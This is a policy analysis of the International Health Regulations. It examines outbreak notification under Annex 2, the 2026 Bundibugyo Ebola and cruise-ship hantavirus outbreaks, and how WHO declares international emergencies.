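The steps with deadlines in hours took up almost none of the time. A national office that complied fully would have saved only a day or two, whereas a suitable test in Bunia might have saved two weeks. Events in Uganda support this. A hospital there admitted an elderly man from Congo on 11 May and took a sample, and a Ugandan laboratory confirmed Bundibugyo virus from that one patient on 15 May.

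The test in Bunia ran on GeneXpert, a machine that tests a sample in a sealed cartridge for particular stretches of a virus's genetic material. Congo built its Ebola surveillance around GeneXpert because it needs far less skill than ordinary laboratory methods. But the Ebola cartridge detects only the common species. GeneXpert is also a closed platform that accepts only its manufacturer's kits, as MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains. Congo's laboratories therefore could not run another company's Bundibugyo virus test on the machines they already had.

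It was reasonable to find the negative result somewhat reassuring, because Bundibugyo virus had caused only one of Congo's 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks. Suppose a test misses the species behind one in 16 such outbreaks but is otherwise perfect. If doctors think there is a 30% chance that an Ebola-type virus is behind a cluster, a negative result lowers that chance to under 3%. If they start at 90%, because patients are bleeding and nurses are dying, it falls only to 36%, which is more than enough to justify sending samples to Kinshasa that day. The right response to a negative result therefore depends on what is happening in the wards.

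WHO attributes the delay to low suspicion among health workers and to other fevers masking the outbreak. That probably explains the first weeks, but it does not explain the two weeks after 30 April, because officials had already suspected Ebola strongly enough to test for it. MSF Access puts more of the blame on the test, but also blames weak laboratories and research funding that arrives only after an outbreak begins and stops when it ends. WHO had recognised the need for better Ebola tests by 2015, when it set out what they should do.

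Unofficial surveillance had picked up similar puzzles in the region. BEACON, an open-access network that tracks outbreak reports, logged four clusters of possible haemorrhagic fever in March and April:

- a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, with no published laboratory result
- a death in Kasaï with similar illness among neighbours, and a negative Ebola test
- 35 cases and five deaths in Burundi, negative for more than 200 pathogens
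- three suspected cases in South Sudan, with negative first tests

Bhadelia and colleagues, who run BEACON, complain that nobody publicly resolved any of these four clusters. They do not claim that the clusters belonged to the Ituri outbreak, and Kasaï is a long way from it. Such clusters are common in the region and usually turn out to have an ordinary cause, so a team that gets a negative result has some excuse for moving on.

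Verification under Article 10 can expose a government that is hiding something, but it does much less when the government is mistaken. If WHO had asked Congo in early May to verify a rumour of Ebola in Ituri, the government could have honestly replied within 24 hours that its samples were negative.

Ituri also missed the 7-1-7 target by most ways of counting. WHO received the alert on 5 May, eleven days after the first known patient's symptoms began on 24 April. The early response was late too, with the in-depth investigation coming eight days after the alert and laboratory confirmation nine or ten days after it. If the mid-April suspicions count as detection, the outbreak was detected before the first known case, so the starting date is unreliable.

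All this happened amid cuts to health funding. WHO's emergencies programme had lost 23% of its staff, according to an oversight committee that Ramakrishnan quotes, and donors met only 58% of its 2025 emergency appeal. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Warns World Set to Miss Every Global Health Target by 2030* (2026) reports a WHO estimate that international health aid had fallen by 30–40% by 2025. Having fewer staff and vehicles may well have slowed the work in Ituri, but the length of any delay is unknown. Even a fully staffed laboratory in Bunia would have got the same negative result, because of the blind spot in the GeneXpert cartridge.

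Testing improved quickly once people knew what to look for. Congo already had some RadiOne machines, made by a small South Korean company, for mpox testing, and they can also detect Bundibugyo virus with the right kits. By early June, seven laboratories and one mobile laboratory were testing samples across the northeast, and a technician in Bunia told Michigan Public that results took between one and twelve hours. Getting samples to a laboratory could take days. Over 90 manufacturers said they had a test or were developing one, though most were at an early stage. On day 45 of the response, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45* still listed no approved test specifically for this virus for use at the point of care.

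## Deciding what must be notified

When national officials learn of an unusual event, they have to decide whether to tell WHO, often before anyone has a diagnosis. They use the Annex 2 test, which is a decision tree. The version below is from the text WHO circulated in 2024.

### Four questions, two of them enough

An official works through the tree in this order:

1. If there is even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype, notify WHO without asking anything further.
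2. If the event involves cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, a viral haemorrhagic fever such as Ebola, or a disease of special local concern such as dengue, answer the four questions below.
3. Answer the same questions for any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause.
4. If at least two answers are "yes", notify WHO within 24 hours. If not, hold off for now and reassess when more information arrives.

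The 2024 amendments added a phrase to the third step that singles out clusters of severe acute respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause". The older text already covered unknown causes, so the change mostly adds emphasis.

Annex 2 also lists circumstances that point to a "yes". They do not bind states, but they set a low bar:

| Question | Examples of what points to "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Many deaths for the place and time, sick health workers, failing treatments, a need for outside help |
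| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause, worse illness than expected, a disease new to the area |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Similar events abroad, a patient who recently travelled, a busy border with weak health controls |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Restrictions after similar events, suspect exports, a tourist area, questions from foreign officials or international media |

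A country that needs foreign help to investigate an outbreak already meets one of the criteria for notification, and a call from a foreign journalist may mean it meets another. The illness that killed four health workers in Mongbwalu would probably have met the first two criteria while every Ebola test was still negative.

The fourth question is about how other governments may react, which has little to do with how dangerous the disease is. WHO has good reason to want to hear about such events early, since it can advise those governments before they close a border. But the question also gives a government more reason to report when reporting is likely to reduce its trade.

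Because two answers out of four are enough, officials can get some of them wrong and still report a dangerous event. Suppose that, for a dangerous event, they have an 80% chance of correctly answering "yes" to each question, independently. They will reach at least two 97% of the time, but would reach all four only 41% of the time. The drawback is that they also report more harmless events. If they wrongly answer "yes" 20% of the time when an event is harmless, they will report 18% of such events. (Real answers are not independent, because an official who is frightened of a disease will tend to see danger in all four questions.)

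### When the 24 hours begin

The 24-hour deadline for notification runs from the assessment, regardless of when the first patient fell ill. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* adds the 48 hours allowed for assessment to this deadline and describes the duty as reporting within 72 hours of detection.

The text of the Regulations is less strict than the system is meant to be. It does not define "assessment" or specify when one is complete. The 48-hour limit appears in a list of capacities that states must build and applies only to urgent reports. Officials who find fewer than two "yes" answers have no deadline for reassessing the event.

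An official who wants more time can therefore wait for another laboratory result and truthfully say that the assessment is unfinished. In the hypothetical outbreak from the first section, where cases double every five days, a week of waiting multiplies the number of infected people by about 2.6. Officials have little excuse for this delay under Annex 2, because an unknown cause counts towards notification.

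### Consultation and confidentiality

Article 8 covers events that do not require notification, particularly those where officials know too little to complete the test. The state should keep WHO advised of such an event and consult it on what to do, and it can ask WHO to help assess the evidence. An official who can firmly answer "yes" to one of the test's four questions, but cannot yet answer the other three, could use this option. A government might also consult WHO instead of notifying it when notification is required, but WHO would still know about the event.

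After notifying WHO, a state must send follow-up reports that also cover the control measures in use and, when necessary, the difficulties it faces and the support it needs.

Article 11 limits what WHO can do with notifications and consultations. WHO may use them to verify and assess the event and to offer help. It may not make them generally available to other states unless the reporting state agrees or at least one of these conditions holds:

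- The Director-General has declared an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the infection or contamination has spread internationally.
- Control measures are unlikely to stop international spread, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international control measures.

WHO must consult the state about its plans to share the information, but does not need the state's consent if a condition holds. It may then also inform the public if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

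Confidentiality makes it less damaging for a government to report an outbreak while it is still small. But neighbouring countries may not hear about the outbreak until it has crossed a border. WHO can reduce this problem by invoking the third or fourth condition before the outbreak spreads abroad, but both require a judgement that the reporting state may dispute.

### The cruise ship outbreak of 2026

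The Dutch-flagged expedition ship *Hondius* left Ushuaia, Argentina, on 1 April 2026. A passenger fell ill within days and died on board on 11 April, and nobody tested him for an infection. His partner had symptoms when she went ashore at Saint Helena on 24 April. She took a commercial flight to Johannesburg the next day and died on 26 April. The flight carried 88 passengers and crew, according to ABC News' *A timeline of the hantavirus outbreak on cruise ship*. A British passenger left the ship at Ascension Island on 27 April and was later in intensive care in Johannesburg.

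Doctors there tested him for the usual causes of pneumonia and found nothing, as *Andes Hantavirus Outbreak on a Cruise Ship, 2026* (2026) recounts. South African specialists began investigating on 1 May after an urgent email from a health official based in the United Kingdom, UNB reports. They suspected a hantavirus, one of a family of viruses that people usually catch from rodents, because the ship had come from Argentina. Smile FM (2026) and *Hantavirus Outbreak Caused by Andes Virus Linked to International Cruise Ship Travel*, an American account, help to fill in who told whom:

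| Date | Who told whom |
|---|---|
| 1 May | A UK-based health official emails South African specialists. |
| 2 May | South African, British and Dutch officials discuss whether the illnesses are linked. The British focal point notifies WHO of a cluster with an unknown cause. The Netherlands sends an alert through the European Union's restricted warning system. A South African laboratory finds hantavirus in the British patient. |
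| 3 May | South African authorities tell the airline that the woman who died may have had hantavirus, and the tracing of her fellow passengers begins. |
| 4 May | WHO publishes its first account, having shared information with focal points worldwide. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) receives a notification. |

Accounts differ slightly on the Dutch role. Van den Berg, Severi and colleagues (2026) write in *Andes virus outbreak linked to expedition cruise ship travel* that both the United Kingdom and the Netherlands notified WHO on 2 May. WHO names only the British focal point as the notifier and mentions the Dutch and South African authorities in connection with further details. The accounts may differ only in what they call a notification.

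It was not obvious which country had to report. Article 6 covers events within a state's territory and has no special rule for a ship at sea. The United Kingdom had a clear link to the event, because Saint Helena and Ascension are British territories and the ship had landed a body on one and a patient on the other. South Africa probably had its own duty to report under Article 9, which covers risks abroad that come to light through imported cases. The British reported the event on the day of the call, although in such cases each government can easily assume that another will report.

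On the facts available that day, the answer to all four questions was "yes":

- **Serious impact:** Two people had died and a third was critically ill, out of about 180 who had been on board. The passengers were mostly elderly and a long way from a hospital.
- **Unusual or unexpected:** Nobody knew the cause when the cluster came to light, and the standard tests were negative.
- **International spread:** People of 23 nationalities were on board, about 30 passengers had already left at Saint Helena, and one patient had taken a commercial flight.
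- **Travel or trade restrictions:** This was a tourist cruise, and ports might well refuse the ship. Cape Verde soon did, according to Think Global Health's *Hantavirus Outbreak Tests Global Health Law Amid WHO Crisis*.

British officials needed only two of these answers and did not need the name of the virus. Later tests identified it as Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to pass between people. Neither list in Annex 2 includes hantavirus. If a farmer in southern Argentina caught the same virus from a rat, his case would probably not be notifiable, because the disease is established there. WHO counted 229 hantavirus cases and 59 deaths across eight countries in the Americas in 2025.

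The United Kingdom notified WHO about a day after the email and three weeks after the first death. A strict reader might count from 24 April, when officials on Saint Helena received the body, but one unexplained death in an older traveller is weak evidence of an outbreak. The pattern became visible only when somebody compared patients from a ship, an island and a hospital in Johannesburg.

WHO had informed every focal point by 4 May. At least two of the conditions in Article 11 seem to have held, because the infection had crossed borders and exposed passengers were travelling home. WHO had told 12 countries that their nationals had left the ship at Saint Helena, and its *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship put the world's health* (2026) says this "led directly" to finding a patient in Zurich. But *Andes Hantavirus Outbreak on a Cruise Ship, 2026* credits a message from the ship's operator,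 and an earlier WHO update says the man isolated himself and contacted the local authorities as soon as he fell ill. WHO's warning may have helped, but he might have come forward without it.

WHO declared the outbreak over on 2 July, after 13 cases and three deaths, all among people who had been on the ship. Health authorities in 33 countries and territories had followed up more than 650 contacts. WHO takes the absence of further cases as proof that the response worked, but van den Berg and colleagues list the effect of quarantine and contact tracing as an open question. Andes virus usually needs close, prolonged contact to pass between people, so the outbreak might have died out with a weaker response. Nobody could have been sure of that on 2 May, when the cause was still unknown.

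### How accurate the test is

The Regulations and the resolution that adopted them call for regular assessment of how Annex 2 works. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* dates the first evaluation to 2009 and 2010. In a 2011 paper in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, Haustein and colleagues gave national focal points test scenarios, compared their decisions and found high agreement.

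Officials can agree and still be wrong, so researchers also measure sensitivity, the share of dangerous events that officials report, and specificity, the share of harmless events that they leave unreported. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) gives the 2011 study's sensitivity as 80% and its specificity as 50%. These figures are very rough because they rest on only five notifiable events and four others. A 2006 WHO workshop using ten events had found 100% and 55%, but WHO published no details of the workshop's methods.

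Edelstein and colleagues ran a larger test on 175 real events, drawn from a list of emerging infections between 1940 and 2004. One investigator applied Annex 2 to each event using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see the investigator's decisions, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been serious, been unusual, spread internationally or led to restrictions. An event counted as a true international concern if the experts agreed on at least two of the four.

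| | Experts: international concern | Experts: no international concern |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 2: notify | 44 | 80 |
| Annex 2: do not notify | 2 | 49 |

Sensitivity was therefore about 96% and specificity 38%. Just over a third of the notifications would have concerned an event that proved important.

The investigator's answers matched the experts' 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions, 81% on international spread, 58% on unusualness, and only half the time on seriousness. WHO could reduce false alarms by defining "serious" and "unusual" more tightly, but that would make it harder for officials to report a threat that nobody foresaw.

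The study has some weaknesses. The experts used the same four criteria as the investigator, so it shows more about how well officials could predict the answers than about whether the criteria are the right ones. Nearly a third of the events involved drug resistance, and most came from rich countries. The investigator also applied the criteria rigidly, whereas real officials use judgement and would discard many of the weakest candidates before applying them.

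The number of false alarms depends heavily on which events officials put through the test. About 26% of the events in the sample were true concerns. With the test's accuracy unchanged, about 8% of notifications would be right if officials assessed a broader mix in which only 5% of events were true concerns. About 61% would be right if they screened events first and half of those remaining were true concerns.

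Officials may not use Annex 2 much, however. Edelstein and colleagues quote an earlier finding of "little evidence" that states use it routinely. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations* reports a 2009 survey in which 47 of 51 American jurisdictions took part. Most used some form of risk assessment to decide whether to tell the CDC about unusual events, but only about a quarter used WHO's algorithm. More than 90% required reports within 24 hours for the four diseases that are always notifiable. A short list of diseases is probably easier to write into local rules than four questions that call for judgement.

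### What a false alarm costs

A test that produces nearly two false alarms for each real one may still be a good test. Let p be the chance that an event is dangerous, C the cost of a false alarm, and M the extra harm from staying silent about a dangerous event. Reporting is worthwhile if:

p > C / (C + M)

If failing to report a dangerous event would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should report anything with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. When an outbreak is doubling every few days, each day of silence increases that ratio and lowers the threshold further. Infections that occur while a government waits for certainty are harder to undo than a mistaken notification, which it can correct the following week.

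By this reasoning, Annex 2 may even set too high a bar for notification. Of the 51 events that the investigator would not have reported, two (4%) turned out to matter. If the ratio were 50 to one, it would have been worth reporting all 175 events.

The argument against reporting everything is that C rises with the number of reports, because WHO has to assess each one and its analysts may start to skim. This was not a serious problem in the early years, when there were few reports. WHO's secure website carried 24 events reported by the United States up to the end of 2011, about five a year. Half were linked to influenza, and the rest included contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill. Edelstein and colleagues considered the test adequate while notifications remained rare, but expected its low specificity to become a burden if states used it more. Anyone adapting the test to AI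 incidents would have to make the same trade-off.

A false alarm may harm the reporting government much more than it harms WHO if other states respond by restricting travel or trade. A health ministry may therefore want a threshold much higher than 2%, even when a low one would be better for the world as a whole.

### Who can send the notification

A National Focal Point may need permission to report an event, unlike the investigator in the 2012 study. Under Article 4, this office sends urgent messages to WHO "on behalf of the State Party" and gathers information from other parts of government. The article does not give it the authority to notify WHO without a minister's approval.

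An official might finish the Annex 2 test and then have to wait for the health minister, who wants to speak to the tourism minister first. Ministerial approval is not part of the test, so a state that misses the deadline for this reason has still broken Article 6. But a government can describe the wait as part of its assessment, and WHO would have trouble proving otherwise.

Edelstein and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not reproduce the political and economic considerations that often affect decisions to report. The system's real sensitivity is therefore probably below 96%, but it is hard to know how far below, because there is rarely public evidence when a minister blocks a notification. Even for China's reports in 2003 and 2019–2020, the best-known cases, outsiders have had to piece together who withheld what information.

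The 2024 amendments require each state to have a National IHR Authority, which coordinates how the country carries out the Regulations. It can be the same body as the focal point or a separate one. States must also take measures to make these arrangements work, including changing their laws where appropriate. A senior authority with direct access to ministers could speed up a decision, but a separate one could become another office that has to approve a notification. The amendments leave it to each state to decide whether the official on duty can notify WHO alone.

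## Declaring an international emergency

The Director-General can declare an international emergency without anyone's agreement, including the affected government's. The Emergency Committee gives its views only when the Director-General asks for them.

### The procedure

Researchers usually divide the definition of an international emergency into three criteria: the event is extraordinary, it endangers other states through the spread of disease, and it may need a coordinated response. The third is easy to meet because the event only has to "potentially" require such a response.

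Under Article 12, the Director-General takes these steps:

1. Form a preliminary view that the event is an international emergency.
2. Consult the government of the state where it is happening.
3. If the government agrees, ask the Emergency Committee what to recommend to states.
4. If 48 hours pass without agreement, ask the committee whether the event is an emergency at all, and then decide.
5. Tell every state the decision, the committee's views and the evidence behind any recommendations.

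A government that objects to an emergency declaration can delay it by about two days, plus the time the Emergency Committee takes to meet. Under Article 49, the government may argue its case before the committee but may not ask for a later meeting. It may also propose ending an emergency already under way.

Under Article 48, the Director-General picks the committee's members for each event, mainly from a roster of experts. At least one should be a nominee of the affected state. The members elect a chair and write a short report, which does not bind the Director-General.

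Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider the government's information, the Annex 2 test, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread, and interference with travel and trade. It does not specify whether the risk of interference counts for or against declaring an emergency. If border closures look likely, the Director-General could declare an emergency to advise against them, or hold back for fear of prompting them.

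The Director-General can renew temporary recommendations every three months, but under Article 15 they cannot continue past the second yearly Assembly after the declaration. The emergency itself lasts until the Director-General ends it. The polio emergency began in 2014, and its committee was still meeting in 2023.

### Legal and practical effects

A declaration creates few legal duties for states. The Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which can cover quarantine, contact tracing, screening or even refusal of entry, but no state has to follow them. The declaration also does not require any government to send money, keep its border open or admit a foreign team.

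Once an emergency is declared, WHO may pass on to other states what the affected government told it in confidence. Since the 2024 amendments, it must also work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, tests and treatments. WHO must share the technical file on one of these products within 30 days of a state's request, if the manufacturer agrees.

The practical effects of a declaration are larger. Eccleston-Turner (2020), in *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, calls it a "clarion call" for political, financial and technical support. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), governments routinely cited WHO's declaration in executive decrees during COVID-19, and courts considered it when they judged whether restrictions were lawful and proportionate. Although WHO has ordered nothing, a minister can cite the declaration to justify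 closing schools, or even closing a border against WHO's advice.

### The pandemic emergency

For an international emergency to count as a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alarm, a communicable disease must be the cause and must meet four conditions:

- **Spread:** The disease has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- **Health systems:** It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
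- **Disruption:** It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- **Response:** It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The Director-General does not have to wait until hospitals are full, because high risk is enough to meet the conditions on spread, health systems and disruption. The condition on the response is stricter than the one for an ordinary international emergency, since the disease must actually require international action. The word "equitable" is odd here because it describes how states ought to behave, not how dangerous a disease is.

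A pandemic emergency, the higher level of alert, brings few new powers. Articles 13 and 15, which cover assistance and recommendations, apply to an international emergency "including a pandemic emergency", so the duties are largely the same at both levels. Declaring one probably serves mainly to get the attention of presidents and finance ministers as well as health ministers. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the 2024 amendments, and the legal effect of a pandemic emergency on them is unclear.

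### The record since 2009

Directors-General have declared nine international emergencies. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) gives most of the dates up to early 2020. For COVID-19, *Conclusions and Recommendations of the Project on the World Health Organization* counts from 31 December 2019, when WHO first learned of the illness.

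| Event | Declared | Time from first notice |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | About a month after the first known cases |
| Polio | May 2014 | No clear starting point, as the disease was long established |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 2014 | Over four months after WHO's first notice |
| Zika and linked neurological disorders | February 2016 | About two months after a regional alert |
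| Ebola in eastern Congo | July 2019 | Over 11 months after the outbreak began |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | 30 days |
| Mpox | July 2022 | About 11 weeks |
| Mpox, second emergency | August 2024 | No clear starting point, as a known disease had resurged |
| Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus | May 2026 | 12 days after WHO received an alert |

The comparison is rough, because an outbreak's starting point depends on who noticed it and when.

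Directors-General have also not declared emergencies for several serious events. WHO first learned of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, in September 2012. The committee met ten times between July 2013 and September 2015, and South Korea had 186 cases and 38 deaths in 2015, but the Director-General never declared an emergency. Yellow fever in 2016, a smaller Ebola outbreak in Congo in 2018, and the hantavirus outbreak on the *Hondius* in 2026 did not lead to declarations either.

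Critics have complained of both haste and delay. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* reports that many people blamed the 2009 influenza declaration for unnecessary fear. Reviews of the West African Ebola epidemic suggested that better preparation and a faster response might have prevented most of its 11,000 deaths.

### How consistently committees applied the criteria

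Mullen and colleagues read 66 committee statements on nine events. They recorded which of the three criteria each committee cited, and how it explained its decision. Similar facts often led to different conclusions:

| Criterion | One use | A conflicting use |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary event | Gaps in knowledge about the virus helped make H1N1 and Zika extraordinary. | Committees never called MERS or COVID-19 extraordinary, although both viruses were new. |
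| International spread | The first Zika statement did not mention it, yet WHO declared an emergency. | The yellow fever committee saw such a risk but advised against an emergency. |
| Coordinated response | A need for coordination counted towards an emergency for H1N1, polio and West African Ebola. | In 2018 a committee advised against an emergency in Congo partly because the response was already "rapid and comprehensive". |

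The 2018 committee seems to have applied a stricter test than the one in the Regulations. A good response can still need international coordination, and the definition does not depend on whether the existing response is adequate.

During the next Ebola outbreak in Congo, the committee met for the third time in June 2019. It called the outbreak extraordinary, accepted that cases in Uganda were international spread, and asked other countries for more money and support. It still concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria. It had debated at length how a declaration might affect the response, including unintended consequences. A month later, after a case in the city of Goma, it changed its advice.

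The committee's members may have been weighing whether a declaration would help, a separate question from whether the event fits the definition. That is a reasonable concern, because a declaration that leads to closed borders can make an outbreak harder to control. But the reasoning is hard to check when a committee presents a judgement about consequences as a finding about the criteria.

*How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* extends the analysis to 101 statements up to November 2023. (PHEIC is the usual abbreviation for an international emergency.) It too finds inconsistency, and some committees gave reasons that are not among the criteria. One wanted the world "to take notice" of Ebola in Congo, and another wanted to "maintain global attention to COVID-19". Statements have become more detailed, though, growing from an average of 1,020 words before COVID-19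 to 2,992 since.

Both studies cover only the published statements, so the committees may have reasoned more carefully in private or explained themselves better at press conferences. Classifying the statements also takes judgement. Mullen and colleagues record that the 2009 influenza committee considered the event extraordinary, but the later study finds no explicit mention of this in the decision to declare an emergency.

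Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026), in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, compare two outbreaks from May 2026 and ask why WHO declared an emergency for Ebola but not for hantavirus, when about 30% of the early patients had died in each. They point mainly to epidemic potential, since Ebola can spread quickly through households and hospitals, while even Andes virus has never caused a large epidemic. They also think that memories of the West African Ebola epidemic and the images associated with the disease made early action more likely. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the features of the two outbreaks and do not cite a stated reason for not declaring an emergency for hantavirus.

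### The mpox decision of 2022

In 2022, mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, spread in many countries that had never had an outbreak. At its first meeting, the committee noted that few patients were severely ill or in hospital. Its members were divided, but it advised that the outbreak was not an international emergency.

The committee met again in July, and Tedros decided that the outbreak met all three criteria. No Director-General had overruled a committee on a declaration before. Article 49 plainly allows this. The definition also gives his decision some support, because it does not require severe illness, although severity may help show that an event is extraordinary.

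The mpox committee was also the first to discuss each criterion openly and in detail, which made the disagreement easier to follow. Some members later complained that the criteria were inadequate. The committee was less explicit in May 2023, when it advised ending the emergency mainly because cases had fallen and it was time for long-term management.

### The Bundibugyo declaration of 2026

Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus on 15 May 2026, and by the next day Uganda had confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala. Tedros consulted the health ministers of both countries and declared an international emergency early on Sunday 17 May. (Craig and colleagues date the announcement to 16 May, the date of the case counts in WHO's statement.) The declaration was the first under the 2024 amendments and the first that any Director-General had made before convening a committee.

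WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) goes through the three criteria. International spread was the easiest to establish, because both Kampala patients had travelled from Congo. On coordination, WHO wrote that countries needed to work together to find out how large the outbreak was and expand the response.

WHO considered the event extraordinary partly because it did not know how large the outbreak was. A high share of Congo's first samples tested positive, which suggested that laboratories were finding only a small part of the outbreak. WHO also cited the deaths of health workers, the insecurity in the area and the lack of an approved vaccine or treatment.

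The Kampala patients had no apparent link to each other, which also pointed to many undetected infections. If one infected person in 100 travelled to Kampala, two such patients would suggest about 200 infections in Congo. If it were one in 500, they would suggest about 1,000. (These proportions are made up, and two cases are too few for a reliable estimate.)

The first version of WHO's statement also included a confirmed case in Kinshasa. A second test was negative, and WHO corrected the statement the same day. The mistake did not affect the decision, since the Kampala cases were enough to show international spread.

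The legal basis for declaring an emergency without the committee's advice is fairly good but not perfect. Under Article 12, if the Director-General and the affected states agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the committee about recommendations. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes the same order in the older text, so the amendments did not create this route. But Article 12 also lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General "shall consider", and on 17 May there was none. The article may only require the Director-General to consider any advice that exists.

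The committee met on 19 May and agreed with Tedros. If it had disagreed, he would have had to either withdraw his two-day-old emergency declaration or publicly overrule his own experts.

Tedros could not issue formal temporary recommendations until he had consulted the committee, so WHO first published ordinary advice. It asked Congo and Uganda to screen departing travellers and to keep people exposed to the virus from travelling abroad for 21 days. It asked other states to keep their borders open, though some soon imposed entry bans.

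Tedros also decided that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency, and the committee agreed. WHO's statement does not discuss the four conditions individually, but the one on spread probably rules out a pandemic emergency. The known cases were in one part of Congo and one city in Uganda, and WHO (2026) rated the risk as high nationally and regionally but low globally.

### What the fast alarm achieved

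The epidemic grew enormously after the declaration. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) and WHO's earlier updates give these totals for Congo:

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 | 80 suspected |
| 20 May | 51 | 139 suspected |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 confirmed |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 confirmed |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 confirmed |

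(Tedros gave slightly lower figures to the committee on 17 November, WHO (2026) records: more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.)

Some of the early increase came from better testing. Congo confirmed about 70 new cases a day from late August to mid-November, and about 62 a day over the following two weeks. This fairly steady count is consistent with a reproduction number close to 1, though laboratories miss many infections.

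The committee met again in August and November, and both times Tedros kept the emergency in place. In his latest recommendations, issued on 25 November and announced two days later, he called for faster trials of vaccines and treatments (Xinhua, *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research*, 2026). He also called for more intense work where cases are rising and for targeted checks on travellers who may have been exposed. The committee stressed the need to prevent infections in clinics, including those from unsafe injections.

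Declaring the emergency before the committee met saved about two days. The usual procedure need not be slow, since Hardiman notes that in 2009 the first committee also met within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. Two days can matter in a growing outbreak, but the virus had already spread undetected for weeks. The 2026 declaration was much faster than those of 2014 and 2019 mainly because Tedros acted as soon as there was laboratory confirmation, whereas the two earlier declarations came months after WHO knew of the outbreaks.

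The declaration probably helped attract money and supplies. WHO released US$3.9 million from its emergency fund in the first days. The European Union gave €15 million and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies, according to Völkerrechtsblog, but people working on the response still reported shortages. The declaration could not replace funding that donors had already cut. The United States had cancelled about 80% of its aid agency's global health awards, and WHO had lost its largest contributor.

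In early November, expert groups recommended adding two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo virus to a trial in Congo, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). No one had ever tested such vaccines during an outbreak. It took nearly six months from the declaration to reach that point.

Uganda had the clearest success. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that when the committee met in August, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. The declaration may have helped by bringing money and attention, but Uganda had already identified its first patient by then and had a working government in the affected area.

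In eastern Congo, health workers often could not reach patients safely. Contact tracers followed up 79–84% of contacts each week in the autumn, below the 95% target. Of 720 deaths in the three weeks before 17 November, WHO counted 452 outside treatment centres, where patients who have not been isolated may infect their families. Nobody can know how many people would have died if the declaration had come later, but declaring quickly was not enough to control the epidemic.

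### One alarm or several

For most of the Regulations' history, the Director-General could either declare an international emergency or not, with no intermediate or higher level of alert. In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee, divided over whether to recommend a declaration, objected to the "restrictive and binary nature" of this system. Tedros also asked for an intermediate level. During the negotiations on the 2024 amendments, states rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that fell short of an international emergency, but added a higher level, the pandemic emergency.

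The argument for a milder alarm is that it could be raised earlier. Suppose that a full alarm does 10 units of harm if it proves false and prevents 90 if the danger is real. It is then worth raising when the chance of real danger is above 10%, by the same reasoning as for notification. If a milder alarm does 1 unit of harm and prevents 30, it is worth raising above about 3%, and it is a better choice than the full alarm up to about 13%.

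The benefit of a milder alarm depends on governments reacting to it more calmly than to the full one. If they closed their borders just as quickly, a false alarm would still cost 10 units, and the milder alarm would be worse than the full one at any level of risk. Governments might also treat the milder alarm as a reason to wait.

WHO's experience with influenza is another reason for caution. In 2009, WHO also had a separate scale of pandemic phases, which it has since dropped. When it declared H1N1 an international emergency, the scale was still at phase 3, below the level that indicated spread between people. Anyone comparing the declaration with the scale could reasonably have been unsure how serious the threat was.

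WHO can already give a graded warning informally. The MERS committee's repeated meetings kept attention on the disease without declaring an emergency. *What needs to be done to control the spread* defends this approach, partly because the committee could keep reminding governments that travel restrictions were unnecessary. MERS was also unpredictable, with more than 140 reported cases in April 2014 but only two between 10 July and 20 August. Regular meetings let the committee respond to such changes, although they did not bring the money or political attention that a declaration might have.

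WHO can also vary its advice within a single emergency. In August 2026 it gave groups of states different recommendations according to their risk from the Ebola epidemic. Africa CDC has created its own continental emergency declaration, which *From PHEIC to PHECs* welcomes for giving African states more say. A regional declaration can reflect a danger that is high in Africa and low elsewhere, though two organizations may then give governments conflicting signals.

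Other reformers would keep the single alarm and change what triggers it. After the West African epidemic, *Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* proposed making the need for outside help a main criterion. This would favour early declarations in countries with weak health systems, where a small outbreak can quickly become unmanageable. But some countries need help with almost every outbreak, so the alarm might sound too often to keep donors' attention.

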